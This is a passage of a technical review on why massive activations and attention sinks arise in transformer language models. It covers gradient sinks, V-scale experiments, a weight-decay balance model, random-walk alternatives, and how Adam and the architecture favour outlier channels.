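The bound describes the effect of a large activation but doesn't explain why the activation grows. Training reduces the loss, not the size of the gradients, and Chen, Lin and Yao do not derive a force that pushes the activations upwards, although their exact formula suggests one. The bracket removes the part of the gradient that points along $h$, leaving a gradient perpendicular to $h$, and a perpendicular step makes a vector longer. For example, a vector of length 10 that moves sideways by 1 ends up with a length of about 10.05. Large gradients would lengthen the first token's vector quickly, and the growth would slow as the RMS rose. Real training is more complicated because the optimiser changes weights rather than activations, and AdamW largely removes the effect of a gradient's size.

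### Measuring the gradients

Chen, Lin and Yao measured the gradient at the normalised input of each attention layer and divided its length at the first token by its average length over the next 31 tokens. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100. They found this in Llama-type models with 0.1 and 1 billion parameters that they trained themselves, and in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. For the four released models, they computed the gradients from the finished weights, so the results don't show what the gradients were during the original training.

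The method may also exaggerate the contrast. Chen, Lin and Yao summed the gradients at each position over a batch of 512 texts, then measured the length of each sum. If the first token's gradients agree from text to text while those of other tokens partly cancel, the ratio is higher for a batch than for a single text.

Most of the excess comes through the value vectors and less through the keys. The gradient on the key explains why. Token $t$ contributes to it in proportion to

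$$A_{ts}\; u_t \cdot (v_s - y_t).$$

When a head gives nearly all its attention to the first token, its output $y_t$ almost equals that token's value vector, $v_s$. The difference in the bracket is then close to zero, but the gradient on $v_s$ remains large.

The measurements also show that, as gradients pass back through a layer, the attention part strongly amplifies the gradient at the first token and RMSNorm then reduces it, so the total gradient in the residual stream usually changes little. The stronger reduction at large activations follows almost automatically from RMSNorm's formula. The feed-forward parts are more informative, because their amplification was much less concentrated on the first token, which suggests that attention is the source.

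### Weakening the gradients on purpose

If gradient sinks cause massive activations, weakening the gradients should shrink the activations even if the attention sinks remain. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with a modification called V-scale, which replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}\,v.$$

The constant $C$ starts at the typical squared length of a value vector, and each head then learns its own. V-scale mainly affects sink tokens because their value vectors are small. If the squared length of $v$ is 1 percent of $C$, the gradient passed back is 1 to 3 percent of its original size, depending on its direction. If the squared length is four times $C$, the gradient is 80 to 112 percent of its original size. V-scale does not directly change the attention weights, which depend only on queries and keys.

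In a 0.3-billion-parameter model trained on 21 billion tokens, V-scale lowered the median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained and were slightly stronger in several layers. The first token's residual-stream vector became clearly shorter, as did the feed-forward blocks' outputs for that token. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model.

V-scale barely changed the larger model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which was 22.83 compared with 22.84 for the baseline. It also made the model easier to compress. When Chen, Lin and Yao converted both models to 8-bit numbers with one fixed scale for each table of activations, perplexity rose to 25.46 with V-scale and to 33.55 without it.

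V-scale also shrinks small value vectors in the forward pass, which could itself affect the activations. A control experiment on the 0.3B model therefore applied V-scale only to the gradients and left the forward pass unchanged. The massive activations shrank about as much as with full V-scale, and the model kept substantial attention sinks.

This control is good evidence that gradients on the value path drive the growth of massive activations, but it doesn't show how. The same gradients also train the early layers to make the first token's value vector harmless. The control weakens this training signal as well as the total gradient, so the activations might have stayed small because the early layers were trained less strongly to turn the first token into a constant.

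### Removing one channel at a time

The bound depends on the RMS of the whole token, not on its largest channel. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026), McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos tested this in a trained 51-million-parameter model. They zeroed the writer weights of one large channel at a time, in every layer, and measured the sink token's RMS and gradient without further training. If the gradient is inversely proportional to the RMS, their product should stay constant. The product was 0.94 when the largest channel was zeroed and between 0.89 and 0.95 when any one of the next six was zeroed.

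The result suggests that the largest channel has no special role in this model, but it is a weak test of the formula. Removing that channel changed the RMS by only about 5 percent. Even if the gradient did not depend on the RMS at all, the product would have changed by about the same amount, less than the spread among the seven results. A model dominated by a few channels would allow a sharper test. In the finished Pythia-410M, three channels account for 99 percent of the sink token's squared length, so removing them would reduce its RMS about tenfold.

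Even if it holds exactly, the formula sets only a floor. To keep the returning gradient below some limit $\tau$, it is enough that

$$\mathrm{RMS}(h) \ge \frac{\max_i |g_i|}{\tau}\,\|\nabla_{\tilde h} L\|.$$

A smaller RMS may also be enough, and nothing in training fixes the value of $\tau$. The condition does not penalise an RMS far above the floor, so it predicts neither a peak nor a decline, but Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues often saw both in their ratio of the largest activation to the median. Something else, such as weight decay, has to limit the growth.

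### Massive activations as constants

An older explanation is that massive activations store constants. In LLaMA2-13B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest activation averaged −1,277.5 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 14.6. They suggested that attention heads require a constant term and that the model, which has no parameter for one, builds it from an expendable token.

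This explanation predicts that massive activations will disappear if each attention head gets a learned key and value that belong to no token. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by training three versions of GPT-2: the standard model, one with an extra sink token at the start of every text, and one with the learned keys and values. All three performed equally well, but only the last had no massive activations.

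The gradient account fits these results too. With a learned key and value, the gradients from later tokens flow into a parameter, so they don't pass back through any token's RMSNorm. An added sink token, however, has its own residual stream and still collects gradients.

The idea that massive activations store a constant explains why a trained model fails when researchers set them to zero. It does not explain why they are so large, because normalisation makes the first token's vector nearly constant long before its largest channel reaches the thousands. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who describe massive activations as implicit parameters, regard their size as a by-product of pre-norm design, which lets values accumulate without limit.

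### Massive activations as a way to rescale other channels

A third explanation starts from the fact that one large channel makes all the others smaller after normalisation. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that models use outliers for this purpose and call it outlier-driven rescaling. Suppose that one channel accounts for a share $\rho$ of the vector's length, and that its learned gain is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gain. Then

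$$\mathrm{RMS}(\text{output}) \le \max_i|g_i|\,\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\epsilon^2\rho^2}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the largest gain is 1, the limit is 0.80 for $\rho = 0.6$ and 0.14 for $\rho = 0.99$. The model can therefore scale the whole input of a layer up or down by changing a single channel. The gains in one model with 24.6 billion parameters fit this idea. Most were close to 1, but the gain of the main outlier channel was as low as 0.004, so that channel shrank the others while adding little itself.

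Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens. The baseline's largest activation was about 6,000. Capping all residual-stream values at 100 made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. When they added gates to the attention, which reduce the attention sinks, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003.

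In the gated model, adding a learned factor for each channel before RMSNorm lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 640, and adding a gate after RMSNorm lowered it to 430. Both changes gave the model another way to rescale, and both slightly improved the loss. In a larger model with the learned factors, outliers still surged early in training, but the surge faded after about the first tenth. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model needed the outliers only until the factors had grown large enough to replace them.

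However, much of this evidence concerns a different kind of outlier. Qiu and colleagues focus on "residual sinks", which are channels with large values at nearly all tokens, like the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues described. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which use learned attention sinks, have residual sinks but no massive activations. The two kinds of outlier must therefore have at least partly different causes, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

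The rescaling and gradient accounts are also hard to separate, because both depend on the same division by the RMS. Capping the activations limits the rescaling, but it also lets more of the first token's gradient pass back. On either account, we would therefore expect training to diverge under a tight cap and recover when gates weaken the sinks. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why training needs rescaling, and weaker gradients at the first token could be part of the answer.

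DynamicTanh, a replacement for RMSNorm, squashes each channel separately, so one large channel cannot shrink the other channels or their gradients. Under both accounts, massive activations should then disappear, as they did in two studies, so this test does not distinguish between the accounts either. Qiu and colleagues report a loss of 2.216 with DynamicTanh, compared with 1.964 for the baseline, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no increase in perplexity. The learning rate may explain why the results differ. In the first study, the plain DynamicTanh model converged only at a learning rate of 0.0005, while the baseline used 0.0043, so both the learning rate and the normalisation changed.

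### Whether sinks or activations come first

Shi and colleagues treat attention sinks as a consequence of massive activations, because a trained model computes the activations first. Chen, Lin and Yao argue instead that the sinks cause the activations.

The two claims are compatible because the first describes the order of layers within a single forward pass and the second describes the order of changes over many training steps. A weak sink could form early in training, before any activation is massive, as it does in the one-layer model of *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*. The gradients that accumulate there would then enlarge the first token's activations. Larger activations would make the token's key more constant, which would strengthen the sink in the next forward pass.

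Existing checkpoint studies do not show whether training follows this order. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues left too wide a gap between their first checkpoints, Xu followed only attention, and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues followed only activations. Kim and colleagues saw attention to the first token rise sharply in the middle and late layers, where that token's vector was also unusually large at the end of training, but their result does not show which came first.

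Experiments that suppress one of the two are more informative. The table shows results from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who trained Llama-type models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

| Change to the model or its training | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 |
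| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 4.5% | 202 |
| No loss at the first 1,000 or so positions | 13.0% | 38,470 |

V-scale suppressed the massive activations but left the attention sinks in place, so sinks do not depend on massive activations. The gate suppressed the sinks, and the massive activations nearly disappeared too. One would expect this asymmetry if sinks drive the growth of the activations during training.

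The last row does not fit the gradient account, under which fewer sinks should mean smaller activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the loss only from about position 1,000 onwards, the sink rate fell by more than two thirds, but the largest activation grew tenfold.

The sink rate may be a poor measure of the gradients here. Researchers usually measure it on short texts, but this model learned to predict only tokens far from the start, and its heads might attend to the first token mainly from those later positions. A head could also stay below the threshold and still collect large gradients. For example, if 3,000 tokens each give the first token 20 percent of their attention, the total weight is 600. Measuring the gradients directly would settle this, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues report only sink rates and activation sizes for these models.

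## What limits the size of the activations

The gradient bound sets no upper limit on the first token's activations, and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues left open why some of their curves start to fall. McClendon and colleagues, in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, explain the peak as a balance between growth and weight decay, and test this by changing the decay during training.

### The balance model

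Let $w$ be all the writer weights of one large channel, joined into a single vector, and let $\tilde g$ be the preconditioned gradient, $M/(\sqrt V+\varepsilon)$ in the AdamW formula. One training step is then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(\tilde g_t + \lambda w_t).$$

Taking the squared length of both sides gives

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 - 2\eta\big(\langle w_t,\tilde g_t\rangle + \lambda\|w_t\|^2\big) + \eta^2\|\tilde g_t+\lambda w_t\|^2.$$

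McClendon and colleagues drop the last term, because $\eta^2$ is tiny, and define the maintaining force

$$\tilde G = -\frac{\langle w,\tilde g\rangle}{\|w\|^2}.$$

This is the rate at which the gradient part of the step lengthens $w$, as a fraction of its current length and per unit of learning rate. Substituting it gives

$$\frac{d\|w\|}{dt} \approx \eta\,(\tilde G-\lambda)\,\|w\|.$$

With a learning rate of 0.0006 and a decay of $\lambda = 0.1$, a maintaining force of $\tilde G = 0.15$ lengthens $w$ by about 3 percent in 1,000 steps. Growth stops when the force falls to 0.1. If the activation $m$ is proportional to $\|w\|$, it also peaks when $\tilde G = \lambda$.

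The height of the peak depends on how the push from the gradients changes as the channel grows. The model assumes a power law for the absolute push, $\|w\|\tilde G = c\,m^q$. Setting $\tilde G$ equal to $\lambda$ then gives

$$m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/(1-q)}.$$

If the push were constant ($q=0$), doubling the decay $\lambda$ would halve the peak. If the push falls as $1/m$ ($q=-1$), the peak is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, and doubling the decay lowers the peak by only 29 percent.

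A push that falls as $1/m$ also determines the shape of the growth. Writing $m = a\|w\|$, the growth equation becomes

$$\frac{d\|w\|^2}{dt} = 2\eta\left(\frac{c}{a} - \lambda\|w\|^2\right).$$

For a vector that starts near zero and a constant learning rate, the solution is

$$\|w\|^2 = \frac{c}{a\lambda}\left(1-e^{-2\eta\lambda t}\right).$$

Early in training the bracket is close to $2\eta\lambda t$, so $\lambda$ cancels and $\|w\|$ grows as the square root of time. Later the bracket approaches one and $\|w\|$ levels off at $\sqrt{c/(a\lambda)}$. The table lists this ceiling and the time scale $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ for a learning rate of 0.0006.

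| Weight decay | Ceiling, relative to a decay of 0.1 | Time scale in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.41 | 16,700 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 8,300 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 4,200 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 2,100 |

Raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.4 should therefore halve the peak, because the square root of four is two.

According to the solution, at a constant learning rate the activation would rise to its limit and stay there, so a fall after the peak must have another cause.

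### Switching the decay off

To test whether decay causes the downturn, McClendon and colleagues resumed training their 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near the peak, in several forks. One kept the decay and another set it to zero. Both used the same batches in the same order and inherited the optimiser's running averages $M$ and $V$, so only the decay differed. The forks ran for 8,000 steps with the learning rate frozen at its checkpoint value, and the researchers measured activations every 100 steps on a fixed set of validation texts.

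The median activation kept rising without decay but fell by 11 percent with it. When the learning rate followed its planned downward schedule instead, the median fell by 18 percent. Decay therefore causes the fall, and the schedule makes it steeper.

This is strong evidence about the general scale of the activations but weaker evidence about the outliers. The largest activation was noisier than the median, and with decay at a constant learning rate it levelled off but didn't fall. The balance model predicts this plateau for a single channel, but a plateau is harder to distinguish from slow growth than a fall would be. The decay also differed across the whole network in the forks, so they don't show that the effect comes from decay on the writer weights of the large channels.

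The rise and fall seems to be general across channels. In the original run, all 98 sizeable channels in one layer and 382 of 398 in another rose and then declined. A cause that acts on all weights, such as weight decay, fits this better than one specific to the largest channel.

Nobody has repeated the forked runs with a larger model. Separate runs with 7 billion parameters suggest the same effect, since the top activation was much larger without weight decay.

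### Varying the decay

The same team then trained with decays of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 under the usual schedule and recorded when the massive activation peaked and how high it got. The slope of peak height against decay, both on logarithmic scales, was between −0.51 and −0.57, depending on how they estimated it. A fourfold increase in decay therefore cut the peak to between 45 and 49 percent of its height, close to the predicted 50 percent. With no decay, the activation did not peak within the run.

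They describe the sweep as a repeat of the fork protocol, but those runs must have started well before the peak, because a run that starts near the peak can't have a maximum half as high.

McClendon and colleagues used the slope to choose $q=-1$, so it isn't an independent test of the model. The growth before the peak is a better test. The norm of the writer weights grew in proportion to the square root of time, as the model requires for that value of $q$. Under a constant maintaining force, it would have grown exponentially.

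Stronger decay also made the peak come earlier. The peak times fit a straight line against the logarithm of the decay,

$$t_{\text{peak}} \approx a' - b\ln\lambda,$$

where $a'$ and $b$ are fitted constants, with a correlation of −0.985. Four points can't establish a logarithm, however. If the peak time were exactly proportional to $1/\lambda$, as the time scale in the simple model is, the correlation at these four settings would still be −0.96. If it were proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, the correlation would be −0.99. The sweep is good evidence that decay controls the timing of the peak, but not that the dependence is logarithmic.

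### Whether noise could produce the same pattern

An older theory gives the same two exponents without any systematic push on the weights. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, consider a network whose gradients are pure noise. Its weights take a random walk, in which steps in random directions gradually carry them away from zero. If $C$ is the number of weights in the vector, the expected squared norm follows

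$$\mathbb{E}\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2 C.$$

Without decay, each step adds $\eta^2C$, so the norm grows as the square root of time. With decay, growth and shrinkage balance at

$$\|w\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}},$$

which is again proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium, because the weights keep changing direction while their length stays the same. In a GPT-2 model with standardised weights, the measured rate of rotation converged to the value that the theory predicts.

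Square-root growth is also common in ordinary weights. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) reports it for the overall parameter norm of T5-base (220 million parameters) over 104 checkpoints. So neither exponent shows that the loss is pushing the outlier weights up.

Momentum makes the two explanations hard to separate, even with the optimiser's own records. AdamW's running average $M$ spreads each gradient over many steps, so each update partly repeats recent ones that are already in the weights. The update therefore tends to point the same way as $w$ even if every gradient is noise. The formulas of Kosson and colleagues imply that, at the common momentum setting of 0.9, this overlap accounts for about 95 percent of the growth in a random walk, and the $\eta^2$ term that the balance model drops accounts for the rest.

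*Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (Ding, 2026) measured these contributions in a model with the Pythia-70M architecture, using the true optimiser state. At step 250, the overlap between update and weights made up 93.1 percent of the total, the $\eta^2$ term 4.7 percent and decay 2.2 percent. By step 20,000, the overlap and decay nearly balanced, at 49.9 and 48.6 percent. The small $\eta^2$ term supports the approximation in the balance model, although these figures cover the whole network and not one channel.

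Ding interprets the overlap as the learning signal, but the early ratio of the overlap to the $\eta^2$ term, about 20 to 1, is almost what a random walk with the same momentum would give. In *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, Chou (2025) found that removing the growth from the perpendicular part of each update hardly changed the weight norm of an image model. This also fits a random walk with momentum, in which that part supplies only about 5 percent of the growth.

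For the 51M model, a rough estimate suggests that noise could account for much of the writer norm, but not all. If the feed-forward parts have the usual fourfold width, a channel has about 20,000 writer weights across the eight layers. At the peak learning rate of 0.0006 and a weight decay of 0.1, the random-walk formula gives them a norm of about 8. The measured norm was 10.8 around the activation's peak, when the learning rate had already fallen.

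The theories differ in how the ceiling depends on the learning rate. In a random walk, the ceiling is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, so halving the learning rate lowers it by 29 percent. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) also uses this relation. In the balance model, the ceiling depends on the learning rate only if the push does. McClendon and colleagues did not vary the learning rate separately.

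In practice, the norms of many weight matrices follow the learning rate. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tracked the query, key and value matrices in a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW. Their norms rose as the learning rate warmed up and shrank as it decayed.

Kosson and colleagues also consider weights that the loss pushes inwards or outwards on average. For stochastic gradient descent with momentum, they find that such a push acts like a change in the weight decay. An outward push of strength $G$ would reduce the effective decay from $\lambda$ to $\lambda - G$ and so raise the equilibrium norm. The two theories could therefore be combined, with noise sustaining ordinary writer weights and a persistent outward push making those of the outlier channels larger.

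### Why raw gradients mislead

Gradients from text not used to train the model can reveal such a push, because their noise should not align with $w$. McClendon and colleagues computed these gradients for Pythia-410M at steps 16,000, 32,000 and 48,000, using 200 batches of 128 tokens from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. For each writer weight, they calculated the mean gradient and the mean squared gradient, then the maintaining force with and without preconditioning.

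After preconditioning, the force on the large channels as a group exceeded Pythia's decay coefficient of 0.01, while the force on randomly chosen channels stayed near zero. Without preconditioning, the force on the large channels was on the order of 0.0001, which would have been too weak to stop decay from erasing the outliers.

For example, suppose a weight is 0.05, and its gradient averages −0.00001 but has a typical size of 0.01 from batch to batch. The raw force is 0.00001/0.05, or 0.0002, which is a fiftieth of the decay of 0.01. AdamW divides the average gradient by the gradient's typical size, which turns −0.00001 into −0.001. The force is then 0.001/0.05, or 0.02, which is twice the decay.

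The raw force is too small, and it also can't be meaningfully compared with $\lambda$, because multiplying the loss by 100 would multiply the raw force by 100 but leave AdamW's steps almost unchanged. Only the preconditioned force is on the same scale as the decay.

The preconditioned values are still approximate because they use gradients from 128 tokens, whereas the optimiser state of the original run was built from about 2 million tokens per step. Gradients from 128 tokens are much noisier, which makes the divisor larger and the force smaller. The measurement is therefore evidence of a persistent push on the large channels, but it doesn't show precisely how far that push exceeds decay. It also doesn't explain which large channels survive, since the forces on channels that later collapsed were similar to the forces on those that lasted.

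*Which the Eye Fears* provides an independent check in a Llama-type model with 1.28 billion parameters. It splits the next AdamW step at the final checkpoint into three parts: the update that the saved averages $M$ and $V$ would produce if the new gradient were zero, the extra effect of the new gradient, and weight decay. The full step would enlarge the massive activations in every layer. Most of the increase would come from the saved averages, the new gradient would add little, and weight decay would counteract some of the growth.

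The new gradient has a small effect partly because AdamW gives it a weight of only one tenth in the running average. The saved averages are built from past gradients of the loss, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the loss. It also describes a single hypothetical step, with only one layer changing at a time.

Weight decay could hardly have limited the activations in that model anyway. The peak learning rate was 0.0001 and the decay coefficient was 0.01, so over all 20,000 steps decay alone would have shrunk a weight by at most 2 percent. With these settings, the balance model has a time scale of 500,000 steps, so it predicts that the run would stop far from balance, with a net upward push remaining at the end of training.

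### What this means for gradient pressure

Chen, Lin and Yao attribute massive activations to the large gradients that accumulate at the first token. Because of preconditioning, larger gradients alone don't increase the norm of the writer weights faster. The size of the update depends on how consistent the gradients are relative to their noise.

A gradient sink can still matter because the first token shares its writer weights with every other token. If the first token's gradients are large and always point the same way, they make up more of the total gradient on those weights and make it more consistent. Weakening them would then reduce the push even after preconditioning. This fits the control experiment by Chen, Lin and Yao, in which changing only the backward pass shrank the massive activations. They did not measure the preconditioned push, and they acknowledge that the optimiser may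 also shape the activations.

An explanation based on gradient pressure therefore also has to show that the gradients at the sink remain consistent over many steps.

### A faster limit

Something besides weight decay also limits the size of the activations. In another set of forks, McClendon and colleagues doubled the writer weights of the largest channel during the declining phase and resumed training with the learning rate frozen. Within 300 steps, 73 percent of the excess in the sink token's RMS was gone.

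Weight decay is far too slow to cause this pullback. If the push fell as $1/m$, doubling a channel that was in balance would leave the push at a quarter of the decay. The channel would then lose less than 4 percent of the excess in 300 steps, even at the peak learning rate. McClendon and colleagues also report that the pullback occurs independently of weight decay. So after a sudden increase, the gradients must push the activation down, and the $1/m$ law describes only gradual growth.

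They then scaled up the 16 largest channels together, by a factor that produced the same increase in RMS but changed the vector's direction only an eleventh as much. Training removed 71 percent of that excess, almost the same share as before. The correction therefore depends more on the overall size of the token's vector than on its direction or one particular channel.

This fast correction seems to act around a level that drifts over thousands of steps. In the forks without decay, the overall scale of the activations kept rising, so the correction did not hold it at a fixed value. Decay may set the long-term level while the loss resists sudden departures from it, but the experiments don't test how the two interact.

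### The unexplained decline

The balance model stops working after the peak. In that model, the activation is proportional to the norm of its writer weights, but at a decay of 0.1 the norm rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation fell from about 45 to 37. The activation per unit of norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The writer weights shrank only when the decay was stronger.

The continued growth of the weights also means that they had not quite reached their limit when the activation peaked, so the balance between the maintaining force and the decay was only approximate. If the activation declined from step 20,000 until the run ended at step 40,000, the rise in the norm implies an average maintaining force of about 0.12, compared with a decay of 0.1.

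McClendon and colleagues say they have not established why the same weights produce less activation. One possibility is that the values of the hidden units, which the writer weights multiply, have changed. These values depend on other matrices that are also subject to decay, so the activation could fall without any change in the writer weights. Another possibility is that a growing share of the norm comes from weights that contribute little at the sink token, for example because noise enlarged them.

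The learned gains of the normalisation could also contribute to the decline. The gain on the largest channel fell from about 1.0 early in training to 0.69 at the end, so later layers read less of that channel and may write less back into it. The same was true of other large channels. The top eight had gains between about 0.65 and 0.84, compared with a median of about 1.25 for ordinary channels. Nobody has tested whether holding these gains fixed would prevent the decline.

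## Which channels carry the outliers and how stable they are

Weight decay acts on every channel, but only a few channels carry massive activations. The residual stream could hold an equally long vector without outliers. In a model with 4,096 channels, a vector with values of about 41 in every channel is as long as one with a single value of 2,600 and zeros elsewhere. The architecture barely distinguishes one direction from another, so something in training must favour single channels.

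### Ruling out the architecture

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels. To measure how strongly a vector $x$ with $n$ channels lines up with single channels, they used its kurtosis:

$$K = \frac{\frac1n\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}.$$

A vector with many channels that points in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, or about 0 in papers that subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis. A token with one channel at 1,000 and 4,095 channels at plus or minus 1 has a kurtosis of about 4,060. In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations.

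LayerNorm was one suspected cause of the outliers, because it subtracts the mean over channels and gives each channel its own gain. A version with one gain for all channels and no mean subtraction treats all directions alike. When this version replaced LayerNorm, the outliers remained and were slightly more extreme.

Another possible cause was rounding, since computers store numbers with limited precision. The modified normalisation let the researchers rotate the whole trained model by multiplying every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by a random rotation. The loss hardly changed, so rounding in the forward pass does not favour the original channels.

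They then trained two models with added rotations. In the first, one fixed rotation sat between the residual stream and every layer. The outliers lined up with the axes in which the layers computed, while the kurtosis of the residual stream was about 3. In the second, each read from and write to the residual stream had its own rotation, and only weak outliers appeared. Both models performed as well as the baseline, so a model does not need outliers in single channels to predict text well.

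These results suggested that Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, was the cause, because it scales each weight's step separately. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), plain gradient descent moves them along that direction, whatever axes we use. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so both weights move equally far. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves only the first weight, so the direction of its step depends on the axes.

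This example shows that Adam depends on the axes, but it does not explain why Adam produces outliers in single channels. Adam's first step spreads the change evenly over all channels, so the preference for single channels must develop over many steps. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause but said they had not proved it.

### Changing the optimiser

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested this suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with two optimisers. With Adam, the excess kurtosis rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, it stayed near zero, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They illustrate the outliers with activations at the last token of a short sentence, so their result is stronger evidence about outliers at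 ordinary tokens than about massive activations at the first token.

In the three-layer toy model from *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, the start token's vector grew steadily longer under Adam. Under SGD, the attention sinks remained but the vector was not unusually long. A rotation cannot change a vector's length, so this effect is separate from alignment. Adam appears to influence both how long the start token's vector becomes and which directions it uses.

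The optimiser SOAP keeps Adam's scaling but applies it along axes derived from the gradients. It rotates the weights into those axes, takes an AdamW step and rotates back. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) compared SOAP with AdamW in models of 125 million parameters. They calculated the RMS of each channel over many tokens and then the kurtosis of those values. This version of kurtosis is 1 when all channels are equally large and equals the number of channels when only one is active. The table shows averages over layers, all with the same learning rate.

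| Architecture | AdamW | AdamW with a larger $\varepsilon$ | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 61.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| Pre-norm with gated attention | 28.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Outlier Protected block | 12.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

The SOAP optimiser nearly eliminated the outliers in the ordinary pre-norm model and improved its perplexity. Raising $\varepsilon$, the constant in AdamW's denominator, also reduced the outliers. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes AdamW adapt less to weights with small gradients. In separate runs, lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced the outliers without slowing the model's progress.

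*From Attention to Activation* (2024) tests OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam processes them. With OrthoAdam alone, kurtosis was lower in the early layers but still rose through the network. It stayed near 3 only when the models also used softmax-1, which adds one to the softmax denominator so that a head's attention weights no longer have to sum to one. Adam's axes therefore do not fully explain the outliers. The learned normalisation gains are another possible cause, because they still act on each channel separately.

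Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this approach in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, replacing Adam with Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole. They also gave RMSNorm a single gain for all channels and added a learned projection to spread large values from the embeddings over more channels. The excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models, and training took only 2 percent longer. When quantized to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam.

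This shows that a model can train for a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Muon alone, because all three changes were present. Kurtosis also can't distinguish a short first-token vector from a long one spread evenly over the channels, because it would be low in both cases.

### What the architecture contributes

The optimiser matters less in some architectures than in others, as the table shows. The Outlier Protected block, which He and colleagues designed, removes the normalisation before the attention and feed-forward parts. To keep training stable, it scales down each part's output and normalises the queries and keys. In models with 7 billion parameters trained on only 6 billion tokens, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with pre-norm but stayed below 10 with the new block, with about the same loss. A version with 1.2 billion parameters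 kept its advantage through 90 billion tokens of training.

He and colleagues connect the outliers to the similarity between tokens. Let $X$ be the activations of $T$ tokens in $n$ channels, scaled so that the average squared entry is one. Their version of kurtosis then satisfies

$$T^2 n K + \sum_{i\ne j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The right side is large when the tokens' vectors point in similar directions. If all the vectors are identical, the right side equals $T^2n^2$. When those identical vectors lie along a single channel, $K$ equals $n$ and the second term on the left is zero. When they are spread evenly over all channels, $K$ is 1 and the second term makes up the difference. Similar vectors can therefore produce either extreme outliers or strong correlations between channels.

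The architecture can make many tokens share one large direction, and the optimiser affects whether that direction lines up with a few channels. In a 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model trained with Adam, the layer with the highest kurtosis, which peaked above 1,000, also had the most similar tokens. He and colleagues report that this relationship changes with optimisers that do not scale each weight separately. They conclude that the extreme outliers in large models come from combining pre-norm with optimisers such as Adam.

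### Which channels carry the outliers

Adam may explain why outliers occur in single channels, but it doesn't favour any particular channel. Before training, the weights of all channels come from the same random distribution, and the layers treat the channels alike. The architecture and the optimiser therefore can't determine in advance which channel will carry an outlier, such as channel 2533 in LLaMA2-7B.

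*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compares models that differ only in their training seed, the number that sets the random choices in a run. The table lists the three largest channels at the sink token.

| Model | Seed | Three largest channels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51M model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
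| 51M model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

No two of the three Pythia runs share an outlier channel. If each run chose three of its 1,024 channels at random, this would happen about 97 percent of the time. The two runs of the 51M model share channel 399, which would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. With only two runs, that is probably a coincidence. The seed also affected how many channels dominated, which layer first produced the outliers and which token became the sink.

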